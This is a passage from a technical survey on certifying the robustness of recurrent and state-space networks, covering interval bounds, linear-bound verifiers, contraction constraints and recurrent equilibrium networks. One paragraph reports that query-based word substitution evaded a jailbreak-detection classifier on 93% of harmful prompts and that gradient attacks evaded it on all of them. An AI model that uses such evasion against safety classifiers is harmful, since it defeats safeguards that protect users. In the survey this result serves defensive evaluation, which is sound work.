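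Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, let the timescale depend on the input. Their model predicts the next output of an unknown physical system, and they bound the effect of a disturbance at a single time step. After k steps, the effect on the prediction loss is at most a constant times k⁵ r^k, where r is the slower of two decay factors, one for the physical system and one for the model. The model's factor comes from a lower bound on the timescale, which exists because the noise is bounded. The bound on the loss effect eventually approaches zero, but at r = 0.99, k⁵ r^k first rises to about 2 × 10¹¹ near step 500.

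Results for whole networks are less complete. In *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026) analyse the Lipschitz boundedness of the full Mamba architecture. They use it as the prediction model in a controller, but leave a rigorous stability analysis to future work.

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, work in continuous time and split the input into one signal that selects the matrices and another that drives the state. If a single quadratic measure of the state's size shrinks at a uniform rate under every possible selection, the state stays bounded for every bounded driving signal. Because the system is linear once the selection is fixed, the same argument bounds the gap between two runs that share a selection signal. In Mamba, one input plays both roles, so perturbing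 it also changes the selection, and this argument does not bound the gap. If each token counts as one unit of time, the uniform rate also amounts to a lower bound on the timescale.

Zubić and Scaramuzza turned a related matrix inequality into a training penalty for a forecasting model that contains Mamba. The inequality requires that no step of the recurrence create energy, measured as a quadratic function of the state. Across seven datasets and four forecasting horizons, the penalty reduced violations by about 92% and changed the error on clean data by less than 0.018%. It did not reduce the error when they added noise or spikes to the inputs or masked parts of them.

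## Does tracking the set of possible states do better than one constant?

For Mamba, bounds that covered all inputs were hundreds of thousands of times larger than the strongest attacks, while bounds along one known sequence came within a factor of about 13. A verifier can work entirely locally, starting from one input sequence and a limit on the perturbation. It encloses every hidden state that the perturbed network could reach and updates this enclosure at each time step. If every output in the final enclosure gives the same label, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

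### Boxes and linear bounds

The simplest enclosure is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Pushing boxes through a network is interval bound propagation. Suppose the box for the previous state has centre c and radii r, and each input entry can move by at most ε. The neurons' total inputs then lie in a box with

centre W_h c + W_x x_t + b

radii |W_h| r + ε |W_x| **1**

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values and **1** is a vector of ones. An increasing activation such as tanh maps the ends of each range to the ends of the new range. The work per step is about that of running the network twice.

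Near a given input, a box can give a far tighter bound than a global constant. The single neuron h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t) from an earlier section has a global Lipschitz constant that grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. But if the neuron starts at its resting state near 0.96 and receives zero inputs that may each be wrong by up to 0.01, the radius of its box settles at about 0.001, however long the sequence is, because tanh is almost flat throughout the box.

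Boxes lose the relations between neurons. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, the box also contains the pair (1, −1). It therefore allows the difference between the neurons to reach 2, although the true difference is always 0.

Linear bounds keep many of these relations. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, set out the method step by step. The verifier first limits each neuron's total input v to a range from l to u, then encloses the activation on that range between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose range crosses zero, the lines are

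lower: uv/(u − l)

upper: u(v − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, these are v/2 and (v + 1)/2. A ReLU whose input range does not cross zero is already linear on that range, so it needs no approximation.

To bound a logit from above, the verifier starts at the readout and works backwards. It replaces each entry of h_T with its upper line if the entry's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes the total inputs in terms of h_{T−1} and x_T, and repeats the procedure until only the inputs and h_0 remain. This gives a linear bound

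logit ≤ k + g_1 · x_1 + … + g_T · x_T

If each x_t moves by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the right side is at most its value at the original input plus ε(‖g_1‖ + … + ‖g_T‖). Contributions of opposite sign cancel inside each g_t before the verifier takes any norm.

### Verifiers that unroll the network

POPQORN, a verifier by Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), extended these linear bounds to recurrent networks. For the products in an LSTM, it needs planes above and below a curved surface such as σ(x) tanh(y). No formula gives the best planes, so POPQORN searches for them by gradient-based optimization, which is slow and is not guaranteed to find them.

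*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster verifier, PROVER. It samples 100 points on the surface and solves a small linear program to find the closest plane below them. The surface may still dip below the plane between samples, so PROVER finds the largest dip exactly, by checking the corners and the points where the derivatives vanish, and shifts the plane down by that amount. A slower version computes five candidate planes for each operation and uses gradient descent to learn the mixture that most improves the final margin.

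For an LSTM with 32 hidden units that processed MNIST digits in seven slices, the two versions of PROVER took 65 and 348 seconds per image, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN, and both certified larger perturbations than POPQORN did. PROVER was also the first verifier to certify speech classifiers. On a data set of single spoken words with 35 classes, it certified 75% of the correctly classified recordings when the noise was 110 decibels quieter than the speech, and 46% when it was 100 decibels quieter.

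Sequence length affected PROVER's accuracy more than network size did. When every pixel could change by up to 0.01, PROVER certified 91% of the images for an LSTM that read them in four slices, but only 63% for another LSTM that read them in seven. Widening the four-slice network from 32 to 128 units raised the share to 95%. The images and allowed changes were the same in all cases, so the drop came from the extra steps, although the seven-slice network may also have been less robust. Ryou and colleagues attribute the drop to approximation errors that accumulate from slice to slice.

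Cert-RNN, by Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), also unrolls the sequence and approximates the nonlinear operations at every step.

The refinement method of Lin and Hong is meant to recover certificates that linear bounds miss. It picks a neuron whose input range crosses zero and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's total input is above zero and one where it is below. A ReLU is linear in each case. For tanh, the narrower ranges allow tighter linear bounds, and the method can choose a better splitting point than zero. If both cases are certified, the original certificate holds. Splitting n neurons can produce 2^n cases, so the method ranks neurons by SHAP scores, which estimate how much each one contributes to the logit. It considers only the top five and allows at most 31 refinements.

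The experiments used 50 images or pen drawings per network. For each input, Lin and Hong raised the perturbation limit in steps of 0.001 until plain linear bounds failed to certify it, then checked whether splitting could certify it at that limit. The table shows how many inputs splitting certified for networks with 64 hidden units that read CIFAR-10 images in slices.

| Time steps | ReLU, recovered of 50 | tanh, recovered of 50 |
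|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error as the sequence gets longer. For tanh networks with 128 units that process pen strokes over 30 to 45 steps, splitting recovered zero to three of 50 certificates. Recovery also declined in small LSTMs, and with eight units it fell from 38 of 49 failures at two steps to 15 of 50 at seven. These counts cover only the first limit at which plain bounds fail, so they don't measure how much splitting extends the certified radius.

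All of these verifiers work for a given length, and their cost grows with the number of steps.

### How a box can grow while every state shrinks

Interval bound propagation does not need to unroll the network, because each new box depends only on the previous box and the current input. A box can therefore follow a network for as long as it runs. Whether the box stays small enough to be useful is the subject of *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, by Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar, which contains this example:

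h_t = U h_{t−1} + (0.5, 0.5) x_t

U is the earlier test matrix E, with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), which rotates every vector by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 0.85 of its length. The input x_t is a single number between −ε and ε. Each input adds a vector of length at most 0.71ε, so every reachable state has length at most 0.71ε(1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …), or about 4.7ε.

Now follow the box. If both of its radii are ρ, the matrix of absolute values turns each of them into 0.6ρ + 0.6ρ, and the new input adds 0.5ε. The radius therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and after t steps it is

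2.5ε(1.2^t − 1)

At step 100 it is about 200 million times ε, although every true state is still within 4.7ε of zero.

The square grows at each step because an upright square must be about 1.41 times as wide as a square turned by 45 degrees to enclose it. U shrinks the turned square to 0.85 of its size, which leaves a net growth of 1.2. No input can produce the states at the corners of the new upright square, but the next step includes them and needs a still larger square to enclose them. Moore described this wrapping effect in his 1966 book on interval analysis. In this example a single constant does better than tracking the set, because the spectral norm alone gives the bound of 4.7ε.

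The same calculation gives a rule for any fixed linear recurrence h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t. If each input entry can move by at most ε, the true states and the step-by-step boxes have radii

true: ε(|B| + |AB| + |A²B| + …) **1**

box: ε(|B| + |A||B| + |A|²|B| + …) **1**

The first sum stays finite when the spectral radius of A is below 1, and the second when the spectral radius of |A| is below 1. If the inputs can reach every direction of the state, both conditions are also necessary. The spectral radius is 0.85 for U and 1.2 for |U|. When A and B have no negative entries, the sums are equal and the box is as small as possible.

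### Is a row-sum norm of 1 an exact threshold?

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, proposes a different criterion for linear state-space classifiers. The largest row sum of |A| must be below 1, a condition the paper calls the "exact threshold between certifiable and non-certifiable classifiers".

The condition is sufficient, because the spectral radius of |A| never exceeds its largest row sum, but not necessary. The earlier triangular test matrix, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), has a row sum of 2.5, yet its box radii settle at 10ε and 2ε when B is the identity matrix. The paper's proof sketch multiplies the radii by |A| at every step, so the spectral radius of |A| determines whether the boxes stay bounded.

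Thapliyal also describes box propagation as exact for linear systems, but the rotation U is a counterexample. A linear classifier can be certified without boxes. Its logit is a weighted sum of all the input entries, so it can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Computing the weights takes one matrix multiplication per step, and the certificate is exact regardless of the row sums of A.

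In the experiments, a classifier with eight state entries read 64 words and decided whether a comment was toxic. A training penalty lowered the largest row sum from 1.091 to 0.999. On held-out comments that the classifiers labelled correctly, the certified shares were:

| Limit on each embedding entry | Row sum 1.091 | Row sum 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.0005 | 9.7% | 36.9% |
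| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% |

The penalty clearly helps box certificates. But a classifier above the supposed threshold still has 41% of its answers certified at the smallest limit, which is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it. The paper is also inconsistent about longer sequences. In one passage the unpenalized classifier's certified share falls to zero by 32 words, and in another it levels off at about 42%. The rule predicts levelling off if the spectral radius of |A| is below 1.

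These certificates do not cover the paper's second model, a nonlinear detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce harmful content. An attack that replaced words after querying the detector's score evaded it on 93% of plainly worded harmful prompts, and a gradient-based attack evaded it on all of them. A logistic regression on the averaged word embeddings separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly on all three benchmarks, better than the recurrent detector. The regression also has a simple exact certificate, since its score moves by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights, although Thapliyal argues for the recurrent design because the regression supposedly offers none.

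### Three kinds of recurrence

A box can lose accuracy within a step if it doesn't account for several quantities depending on the same input. It can also lose accuracy across steps, because carrying the best box for one state forward may produce a larger box than the best one for the next state. Xie and Alanwar call a type of enclosure "exact in time" for a recurrence when the loss across steps never occurs.

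Tracking boxes through time adds no slack for diagonal recurrences without negative entries, such as Mamba, the real-valued version of S4D (an earlier state-space layer), and minGRU (a simplified GRU whose gate depends only on the input). Each state entry follows h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t with a_t between 0 and 1. A higher old state never gives a lower new state, so the highest possible new state comes from the highest possible old one. If a_t and u_t can take any values in their own ranges at each step, the recurrence can reach both ends of the box, and all the slack comes from computing those ranges.

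Some state-space layers, including the original S4D, S5 and LRU, use complex numbers instead. Multiplying a state entry by a complex number λ rotates it in the plane by an angle θ and scales its length by |λ|. A box grows by a factor of |λ|(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which can be as much as 1.41|λ|. The rotation U corresponds to |λ| = 0.85 and θ = 45 degrees.

A disk avoids this growth because a rotated disk is still a disk. Its radius follows

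ρ_t = |λ| ρ_{t−1} + |b| ε

for a single real input with weight b. The disk still loses some accuracy, since each input moves the state along a line segment and the method replaces the segment with a full disk. But Xie and Alanwar prove that ρ_t is never more than π/2, or about 1.57, times the distance from the centre to the farthest reachable state. Projected onto a direction chosen at random, a segment keeps on average 2/π of its length. In some direction the segments must therefore add up to at least 2/π of the disk's radius.

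This guarantee requires a fixed λ. If λ depends on the input, as it would in a complex version of Mamba, no single factor bounds the loss.

In gated cells, boxes can fail even when the cell is contracting. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two units, nearly open input and output gates, a nearly closed forget gate and U as the candidate's recurrent matrix. Its true states differ by at most a constant times ε, but for every ε above zero, the box for the hidden state eventually becomes at least 0.94 wide, out of a possible 2. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the box reaches half its final width after 90 steps. In 2,000 random runs with inputs of that size, the states varied by only about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

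### What happened in trained networks

Xie and Alanwar fixed these predictions and the criteria for success before the main runs. They tested the predictions on networks with two layers of width 64, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each review had up to 512 words and followed up to 4,096 words of neutral licence text.

They measured looseness by dividing the margin lost under a box bound by the margin that a very small worst-case perturbation actually removes. A perfect bound has a ratio of 1. For ordinarily trained networks with nonnegative diagonal recurrences, the ratio ranged from 508 to 178,000, with S4D at the low end and Mamba at the high end. Extending the neutral text from 256 to 4,096 words multiplied each network's median ratio by only 0.69 to 1.06, so the boxes did not get much looser with time.

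For two networks with complex recurrences, the bounds depended heavily on the shape of the enclosure. With boxes, the ratio was about 5 × 10⁶⁵ on the review alone, and with 1,024 or more words of preceding text, the bounds for almost every review exceeded the largest number the computer could represent. With disks and the same weights, the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length.

For LSTMs and GRUs, looseness was expected to grow at least tenfold with the length of the text. It did not, because the boxes had already reached their maximum size within the review, even at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The boxes grew this large because the interval calculation expands them at each word. In a separate measurement on the median review, it enlarged a small box by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word, even though small differences between true states shrank over time.

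Another test changed a single word at various distances from the end of the text. For gated cells, the largest change that boxes could certify fell, by 16 words from the end, to at most about 1/8,000 of its value for the last word. At 128 words from the end, boxes could not certify a change of any size.

Linear bounds did much better. CROWN, a general verifier that uses the backward calculation described above, certified at least a tenth of its last-word radius at a distance of 64 words, on all 20 reviews tried for each network. But each bound took 160 to 181 seconds. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation and bounds the intermediate neurons with boxes, certified nothing at that distance, so the intermediate boxes cause the failure.

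Zonotopes lie between these two methods. They represent a set as a centre plus a sum of line segments, which preserves relations between neurons, and they merge segments into a box once their number exceeds a budget. With a budget of 2,048 segments, most reviews kept a tenth of the last-word radius up to 128 words for GRUs and 512 for LSTMs. At 1,024 words, no GRU reviews did, and the share of LSTM reviews that did ranged from 14% to 58.5% across runs, below the 80% Xie and Alanwar had predicted. Larger budgets extended these lengths. Nobody knows whether any enclosure of fixed size can certify gated cells at every length.

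For Mamba, boxes certified larger changes to distant words than to recent ones, because distant words have less effect. The median factor was 10 to 18 for a word 1,024 words back. A zonotope with 256 segments certified changes 110 times as large as boxes did for the last word, and 30 times as large for a word 512 words back. Across the diagonal networks, a zonotope bound at that distance took as much computation as 34 to 110 box calculations. Zonotopes improved the constant but did not change how the bound behaves over time.

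### Certificates for text of any length

If boxes are exact in time, their limit can be calculated directly. Take one state entry with a between 0.89 and 0.91 and u between 0.9 and 1.1 at every step. Write a_c and u_c for the midpoints of these ranges, a_r and u_r for their half-widths, and a_hi for the largest a. The method of Xie and Alanwar updates the centre and radius of the box by

c ← a_c c + u_c

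r ← a_hi r + a_r |c| + u_r

The centre converges to u_c/(1 − a_c) = 10 and the radius to (a_r × 10 + u_r)/(1 − a_hi), or about 2.2. Once the state is between 7.8 and 12.2, no allowed input can move it out. The true limits are 8.2 and 12.2, so this simple update is slightly loose at the lower end.

The same calculation works for a repeated passage of text. The updates for its words combine into one update for the whole passage, and repeating that update also converges. In a deeper network, the final boxes of one layer repeat with the same period and become the inputs to the next. The resulting certificate holds even if an attacker perturbs every copy of the passage differently, and the computation it requires depends on the length of one copy rather than on the number of copies.

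This certificate covers only the limit of infinitely many copies. In the example, a network that starts from zero has states of about 1 and 1.9 after the first two steps, well outside the final box. To cover every number of copies, including none, Xie and Alanwar enlarge the box so that it also contains the path from zero to the limit. In the example, the enlarged box has to cover everything from 0 to 12.2.

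With that enlargement, far fewer reviews can be certified. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the certificate for the infinite limit succeeded on 84% to 93.5% of the reviews for the ordinarily trained diagonal networks, while the certificate for every number of copies succeeded on at most 0.5%. In many Mamba and minGRU networks, some state entries change so slowly that the path from zero to the limit is very long.

Speed is not the obstacle. On one processor thread, the certificate for every number of copies took 0.1 to 0.65 seconds per review.

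### Slow channels that training overlooks

Certified training adds the boxes' effect on the margin to the loss to try to shrink the boxes. This loss usually covers only documents of limited length, which leaves a loophole in Mamba and minGRU. Both multiply the input to each state entry, or channel, by roughly 1 − a, which also determines how fast the channel forgets.

Suppose each step adds (1 − a)q to a channel's radius. After T steps the radius is q(1 − a^T), which approaches q as T grows. With a = 0.9999, the radius reaches only 5% of q after a 512-word document. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making a channel slower, without reducing the radius it reaches on longer text. Training cannot reduce the loss this way for the S4D-type layer in these experiments, because that layer does not scale its inputs by 1 − a.

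Xie and Alanwar first found the effect in networks they had trained to resist synonym substitution, in which an attacker may replace each word with any of up to eight similar words. Mamba and minGRU lost their certificates for infinitely repeated text, while the S4D-type network kept them. Most of the failures due to wide boxes came from channels with memories longer than the 512-word training documents. Xie and Alanwar had predicted that certified training would carry over to unlimited text, and they stopped that study when it did not.

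Their remedy is to compute the training loss from a certificate that covers any number of copies, with or without a cap on how long a channel can remember. A second study trained three networks of each type on the same film reviews, and the remedy worked for minGRU. With a cap of 512 words, average accuracy on unaltered reviews was 83.7%, about the same as without the remedy. The networks had certificates for any number of copies on 72.2% of reviews, only 2.8 percentage points fewer than for the review alone. The remedy also worked without the cap.

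Mamba kept 99% of its certificates under the same training, but its accuracy fell by 9.9 points on average, and two of the three networks ended below the 78% minimum that Xie and Alanwar had set. A more gradual training schedule, without any remedy, preserved 78.5% of Mamba's certificates for the infinite limit, so the schedule was partly responsible for the earlier collapse. Computing the loss at the infinite limit preserved at least 80% of the certificates for both types and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.2 points, but those certificates do not cover any finite text.

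The networks are robust partly because they forget. After 4,096 further neutral words, those with a 512-word cap retained no detectable trace of the review. On a separate task that requires memory, only a cap of 2,048 words both preserved the certificates for every number of copies and kept memory performance within 5 points of ordinary certified training. That cap is twice the span to be remembered.

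The certificates also depend on the context repeating a single word. When the context was one neutral word repeated any number of times, the networks trained with the cap and the new loss had certificates on 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for minGRU. When the context could be any sequence of words from a set of 8 or 64, they had none. All of these networks are far smaller than deployed language models, and none was pretrained. The certificates also assume exact arithmetic. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of them with safe rounding, but the guarantees still do not apply to a network that runs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

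## Can a network be built to have a small constant, and what does it lose?

Certified training rewards small boxes but does not restrict the weights. A stricter approach limits the weights so that every network training can reach has a bounded constant. A small constant is easy to obtain, but it does not guarantee a larger certified radius m/(√2 L). Dividing the readout W_y by 10 divides both L and every margin m by 10, so the radius stays the same. A limit on the weights should therefore be judged by how well the network can still do its task.

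### Penalising or projecting the recurrent matrix

The simplest method is to add a multiple of ‖W_h‖ to the training loss. This penalty pushes the norm down but does not guarantee a particular value, so someone has to check the norm after training.

Projection enforces the limit throughout training. After each gradient step, Miller and Hardt compute the singular values of W_h, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, and lower any value of 1 or more to just below 1. If the singular values are 1.3, 0.8 and 0.2, only the first changes. Dividing the whole matrix by its norm would give 1, 0.62 and 0.15, which also weakens the two directions that were already within the limit.

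The Lipschitz constant can still be large when the norm of the recurrent weight matrix is just below 1. If the input changes at every step, the bound can reach 1,000 times ‖W_x‖‖W_y‖ at a norm of 0.999 and 20 times at 0.95.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling*, divide all three weight matrices of a ReLU network by their norms. They also set negative weights to zero, which makes the output a convex function of the input and speeds up the optimisation inside a controller. They conclude that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, but this bound holds only for a change at a single step. The recurrence h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t, with nonnegative inputs, meets all their conditions, but its constant for changes to all T inputs is √T. The error is in a lemma that bounds the constant of one step by the larger of ‖W_x‖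 and ‖W_h‖. Both norms are 1 in this example, yet if the old state and the input both rise by 1, a joint change of length √2, the new state rises by 2. Their method adds 0.001 to the divisor, which keeps the norms near 0.999, so the constant in this example would level off at about 22 as T grows.

The measured constants for these networks were below 1, but they were estimated from random pairs of inputs, which can miss the worst pair. The norm limit had mixed effects on accuracy. With two layers of 64 neurons, the limited network had a mean squared test error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ on a simulated chemical reactor, compared with 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ for an earlier convex network without a norm limit. With 256 neurons per layer, the earlier network's training became unstable and its error rose to 358, while the limited network's error was 7.7 × 10⁻⁵.

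### Orthogonal recurrent matrices

An orthogonal matrix W_h satisfies W_hᵀW_h = I, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. Without an activation, a change to one input therefore keeps its full size in the state at every later step. This helps with vanishing gradients, but changes to different inputs can add up. If W_x is the identity matrix, the constant for the last state is √T for a total budget and T for a per-step budget, as in the scalar recurrence with a = 1. The rotations between steps don't reduce these constants, because an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that they all point the same way in the last state.

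One way to build an orthogonal matrix W_h is to take a skew-symmetric matrix S, whose transpose is −S, and compute W_h = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹. For 64 neurons, S has 2,016 free entries, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted matrix. *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (Erichson, Azencot and colleagues, 2020) notes that orthogonal networks train more stably but are less expressive and less accurate, and that most need a matrix inverse at every training step.

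Miller and Hardt cite work by Vorontsov and colleagues in which constraining the norm to exactly 1 reduced performance on several tasks. Vorontsov and colleagues proposed allowing a range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε instead. Even ε = 0.01 gives up most of the guarantee over 1,000 time steps, because 1.01^1000 is about 21,000 and 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004.

### What the Lipschitz RNN guarantees

The network that Erichson and colleagues call the Lipschitz RNN follows the equation

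dh/dt = A h + tanh(W h + U x + b)

The name refers to tanh, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The design does not prescribe a constant from input to output.

Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of −(A + Aᵀ)/2, which measures how strongly the linear part pulls states together. By their main theorem, if W is invertible and λ exceeds its spectral norm ‖W‖, every trajectory converges exponentially to the equilibrium, if there is one. Under the same condition, subtracting two runs shows that changing the input by at most ε at every time changes the state by at most ‖U‖ε/(λ − ‖W‖). But nothing keeps λ − ‖W‖ above a chosen value, and Erichson and colleagues say that the weights may leave the stable region during training.

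The theorem also covers only continuous time, whereas the trained network runs in discrete steps. Suppose A has eigenvalues −0.01 ± i, W is negligible and the step size is 0.1. In continuous time, the difference between two hidden states fades, but forward Euler, the simplest integration method, multiplies it by about 1.004 per step. Erichson and colleagues did find in experiments that their network was more robust to perturbed inputs than other continuous-time recurrent networks, but those experiments don't guarantee a bound on its sensitivity.

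### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Projecting W_h to keep ‖W_h‖ below 1 excludes many stable networks, such as the one whose W_h has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). The contraction inequalities allow more networks, but solving a linear matrix inequality at every training step is slow. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) avoids this step by constructing a matrix that automatically satisfies the inequality, then computing the weights from it.

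A recurrence with one state entry shows how this works:

h_t = a h_{t−1} + b x_t, y_t = c h_t

Its incremental gain, the bound on output differences that holds at every length, is |bc|/(1 − |a|). Suppose the gain must stay below γ. Training can freely change a 2 × 2 matrix X and two numbers, c and β. The weights follow in three steps:

1. Compute XᵀX and add a tiny positive number to its diagonal. Call the diagonal entries p and s and the off-diagonal entry q. A matrix built this way has only positive eigenvalues, so |q| is less than √(ps), which is at most (p + s)/2.
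2. Add c²/γ to p and β²/γ to s, and let e be half the sum of the two results.
3. Set a = q/e and b = β/e.

The gain is then |cβ|/(e − |q|). Step 1 makes e − |q| greater than (c² + β²)/(2γ), which is at least |cβ|/γ, so the gain is below γ. For example, let X have rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), with c = 2 and β = 3. Then p = 10, s = 5 and q = 5. For γ = 0.5, the recipe gives a = 0.24 and a gain of 0.39. For γ = 5, the same free numbers give a = 0.57 and a gain of 1.58. Gradient descent can change the free numbers to any values, and the gain will stay below γ.

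A full recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has a state h_t and a vector of neuron outputs w_t:

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b_h

w_t = φ(C_1 h_t + D_11 w_t + D_12 x_t + b_w)

y_t = C_2 h_t + D_21 w_t + D_22 x_t + b_y

The vector w_t appears on both sides of the second equation, so the network has to find an equilibrium at every time step. If D_11 has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones and the network can compute them in order.

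To make a REN contracting, the recipe forms H = XᵀX + εI, where ε is a small positive number, and divides H into three rows and three columns of blocks. The outer blocks match the state and the middle ones match the neurons. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Set E = (H_11 + H_33 + Y − Yᵀ)/2, where Y is another free matrix. E plays the role of e.
2. Set A = E⁻¹H_31 and B_1 = E⁻¹H_32.
3. Write H_22 as 2Q − L − Lᵀ, where Q is diagonal and L lies below the diagonal. Q supplies the multipliers for the activation slopes, as in the contraction test.
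4. Set D_11 = Q⁻¹L and C_1 = −Q⁻¹H_21.

The remaining weights and the biases are free. Every contracting REN has a finite incremental gain, but this recipe doesn't set its value. To prescribe γ, Revay and colleagues add terms to H that contain γ and the input and output weights, similar to the terms c²/γ and β²/γ above.

RENs include all stable linear systems, all deep feedforward networks and all earlier families of contracting recurrent networks. The certificate uses a large share of a REN's parameters. One test network has 75 state entries, 150 neurons and about 118,000 parameters, 90,000 of them in X. A plain recurrent network with the same number of parameters has 340 neurons.

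### R2DN: the same guarantee with less computation

Solving for the equilibrium makes a REN slow. Barbara and colleagues' R2DN avoids this by setting D_11 to zero and replacing the single layer of activations with a deep feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The linear part of the model stores the state and exchanges signals with this network. If the linear part has a gain below 1 along that loop, differences shrink on every pass and the whole model is contracting.

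The one-entry recipe with γ = 1 produces such a linear part. In matrix form, C_1 replaces c and a free matrix replaces β. To prescribe a gain γ for the whole model, Barbara and colleagues also keep the norms of D_12 and D_21 below √γ and set the direct link D_22 to zero. They note that removing D_22 may limit what the model can express when γ is small.

Wang and colleagues, in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, call small-gain tests, which multiply the gains around a loop, scalable but potentially very conservative. Barbara and colleagues answer that training adjusts both parts of the loop together. If rescaling the signals between the parts would let a model pass the test, the learned weights can include that rescaling.

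The table shows the average computation time for contracting RENs and R2DNs with similar numbers of parameters on the same graphics processor. Times are per time step for the first three tasks and per image for the last two.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling aircraft vibrations | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 |
| Estimating the state of a reaction-diffusion system | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 |
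| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 |
| Classifying MNIST images pixel by pixel | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 |

R2DN trained up to about ten times faster than the RENs. The RENs computed their neurons one after another, which is inefficient on a graphics processor, so the advantage may be smaller on other hardware. R2DN was slightly less accurate on aircraft vibrations and CIFAR-10, more accurate at state estimation and about equal on the other two tasks. None of the tested models had a prescribed gain, and Barbara and colleagues did not perturb the inputs to compare robustness. Their results therefore show that contracting networks can now be trained much faster, but not how much accuracy is lost when γ is small.

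### Uses in control

Schulze and colleagues used a REN with a prescribed gain of 0.5 to infer a robot arm's load. They compared it with an LSTM behind the same low-pass filter on a real robot as the arm picked up dumbbells of 3 and 2 kg. The table gives errors as percentages of the errors of a controller with no learned correction.

| Error | REN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Position, undisturbed | 78% | 45% |
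| Velocity, undisturbed | 88% | 149% |
| Velocity, disturbed | 116% | 665% |

The disturbance was made up of sine waves at 5 and 10 Hz. The REN kept most of its accuracy, whereas the LSTM got worse on every measure. But the LSTM had much smaller position errors without the disturbance, and also in simulation (28% against the REN's 45%). The test was also hard on this LSTM because it was most sensitive near 5 Hz. The two networks also differed in size and structure, so the gain limit may not explain the whole difference in their results.

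Other work from 2026 uses contraction to make guarantees about entire control systems. A controller often cannot measure a machine's full state, so a second system, an observer, estimates it. For linear systems, engineers can design the controller and the observer separately and then connect them. Gokhale and colleagues prove a similar separation principle for nonlinear systems in which both parts are contracting, and they bound the error when the model's parameters are slightly wrong. In *Contracting Neural Networks*, they also parameterise the weight matrices that guarantee contraction and show how to design controllers that make such networks follow a target value.

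A network with an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant can still produce the same output for every input. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) introduces a REN that also has a lower limit on how much its output changes when its input changes, so different input sequences must produce different outputs. The network then has an exact inverse of the same type, which a controller can use to find the input that produces a desired output.

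### How memory raises the bound

Limiting the constant for sequences of every length conflicts with remembering distant inputs. Suppose the effect of an input change is multiplied by r at each step and must still be at least 1% of its original size after k steps. Then r^k must be at least 0.01, so r must be at least 0.01^(1/k). The table shows how large the bound for changes at all steps can then become, as a multiple of the effect of a change at the last step.

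| Steps to remember | Smallest r | Limit on each step's change | Limit on the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 22 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 218 | 10.4 |

The bound grows in proportion to the memory span if the input change is limited at each step, and as the square root of the span if the total change is limited. Reducing the weight of each input to 1 − r, as Mamba roughly does, keeps the sum of the weights at 1. But for a memory of 1,000 steps, a new input has a weight of only 0.0046, and one from 1,000 steps ago has a weight of 0.000046. This scaling reduces the effects of persistent noise and a single remembered event by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

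The same limit exists in continuous time. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) shows that the fraction of a signal left after a delay τ is at most e^(τ(‖W‖ − 1)). Keeping 1% of a signal for 100 time units therefore requires ‖W‖ to be at least 0.954.

*The Cost of Long Memory* tests how well networks with a fixed contraction factor, which forces them to forget past inputs, can reproduce targets whose memory of those inputs fades in different ways. A diagonal state-space model left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained when the target's memory faded at the contraction rate, 1.1% when it followed a power law, and 4.5% when it faded exponentially but more slowly than the contraction rate. Widening the network did not reduce the 4.5%, so the limit came from contraction rather than a lack of neurons.

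### A memory that does not fade

That calculation assumes that a memory fades gradually. A network can also store information in a choice between stable states, as the neuron tanh(2h + x) from an earlier section can. A steeper version is

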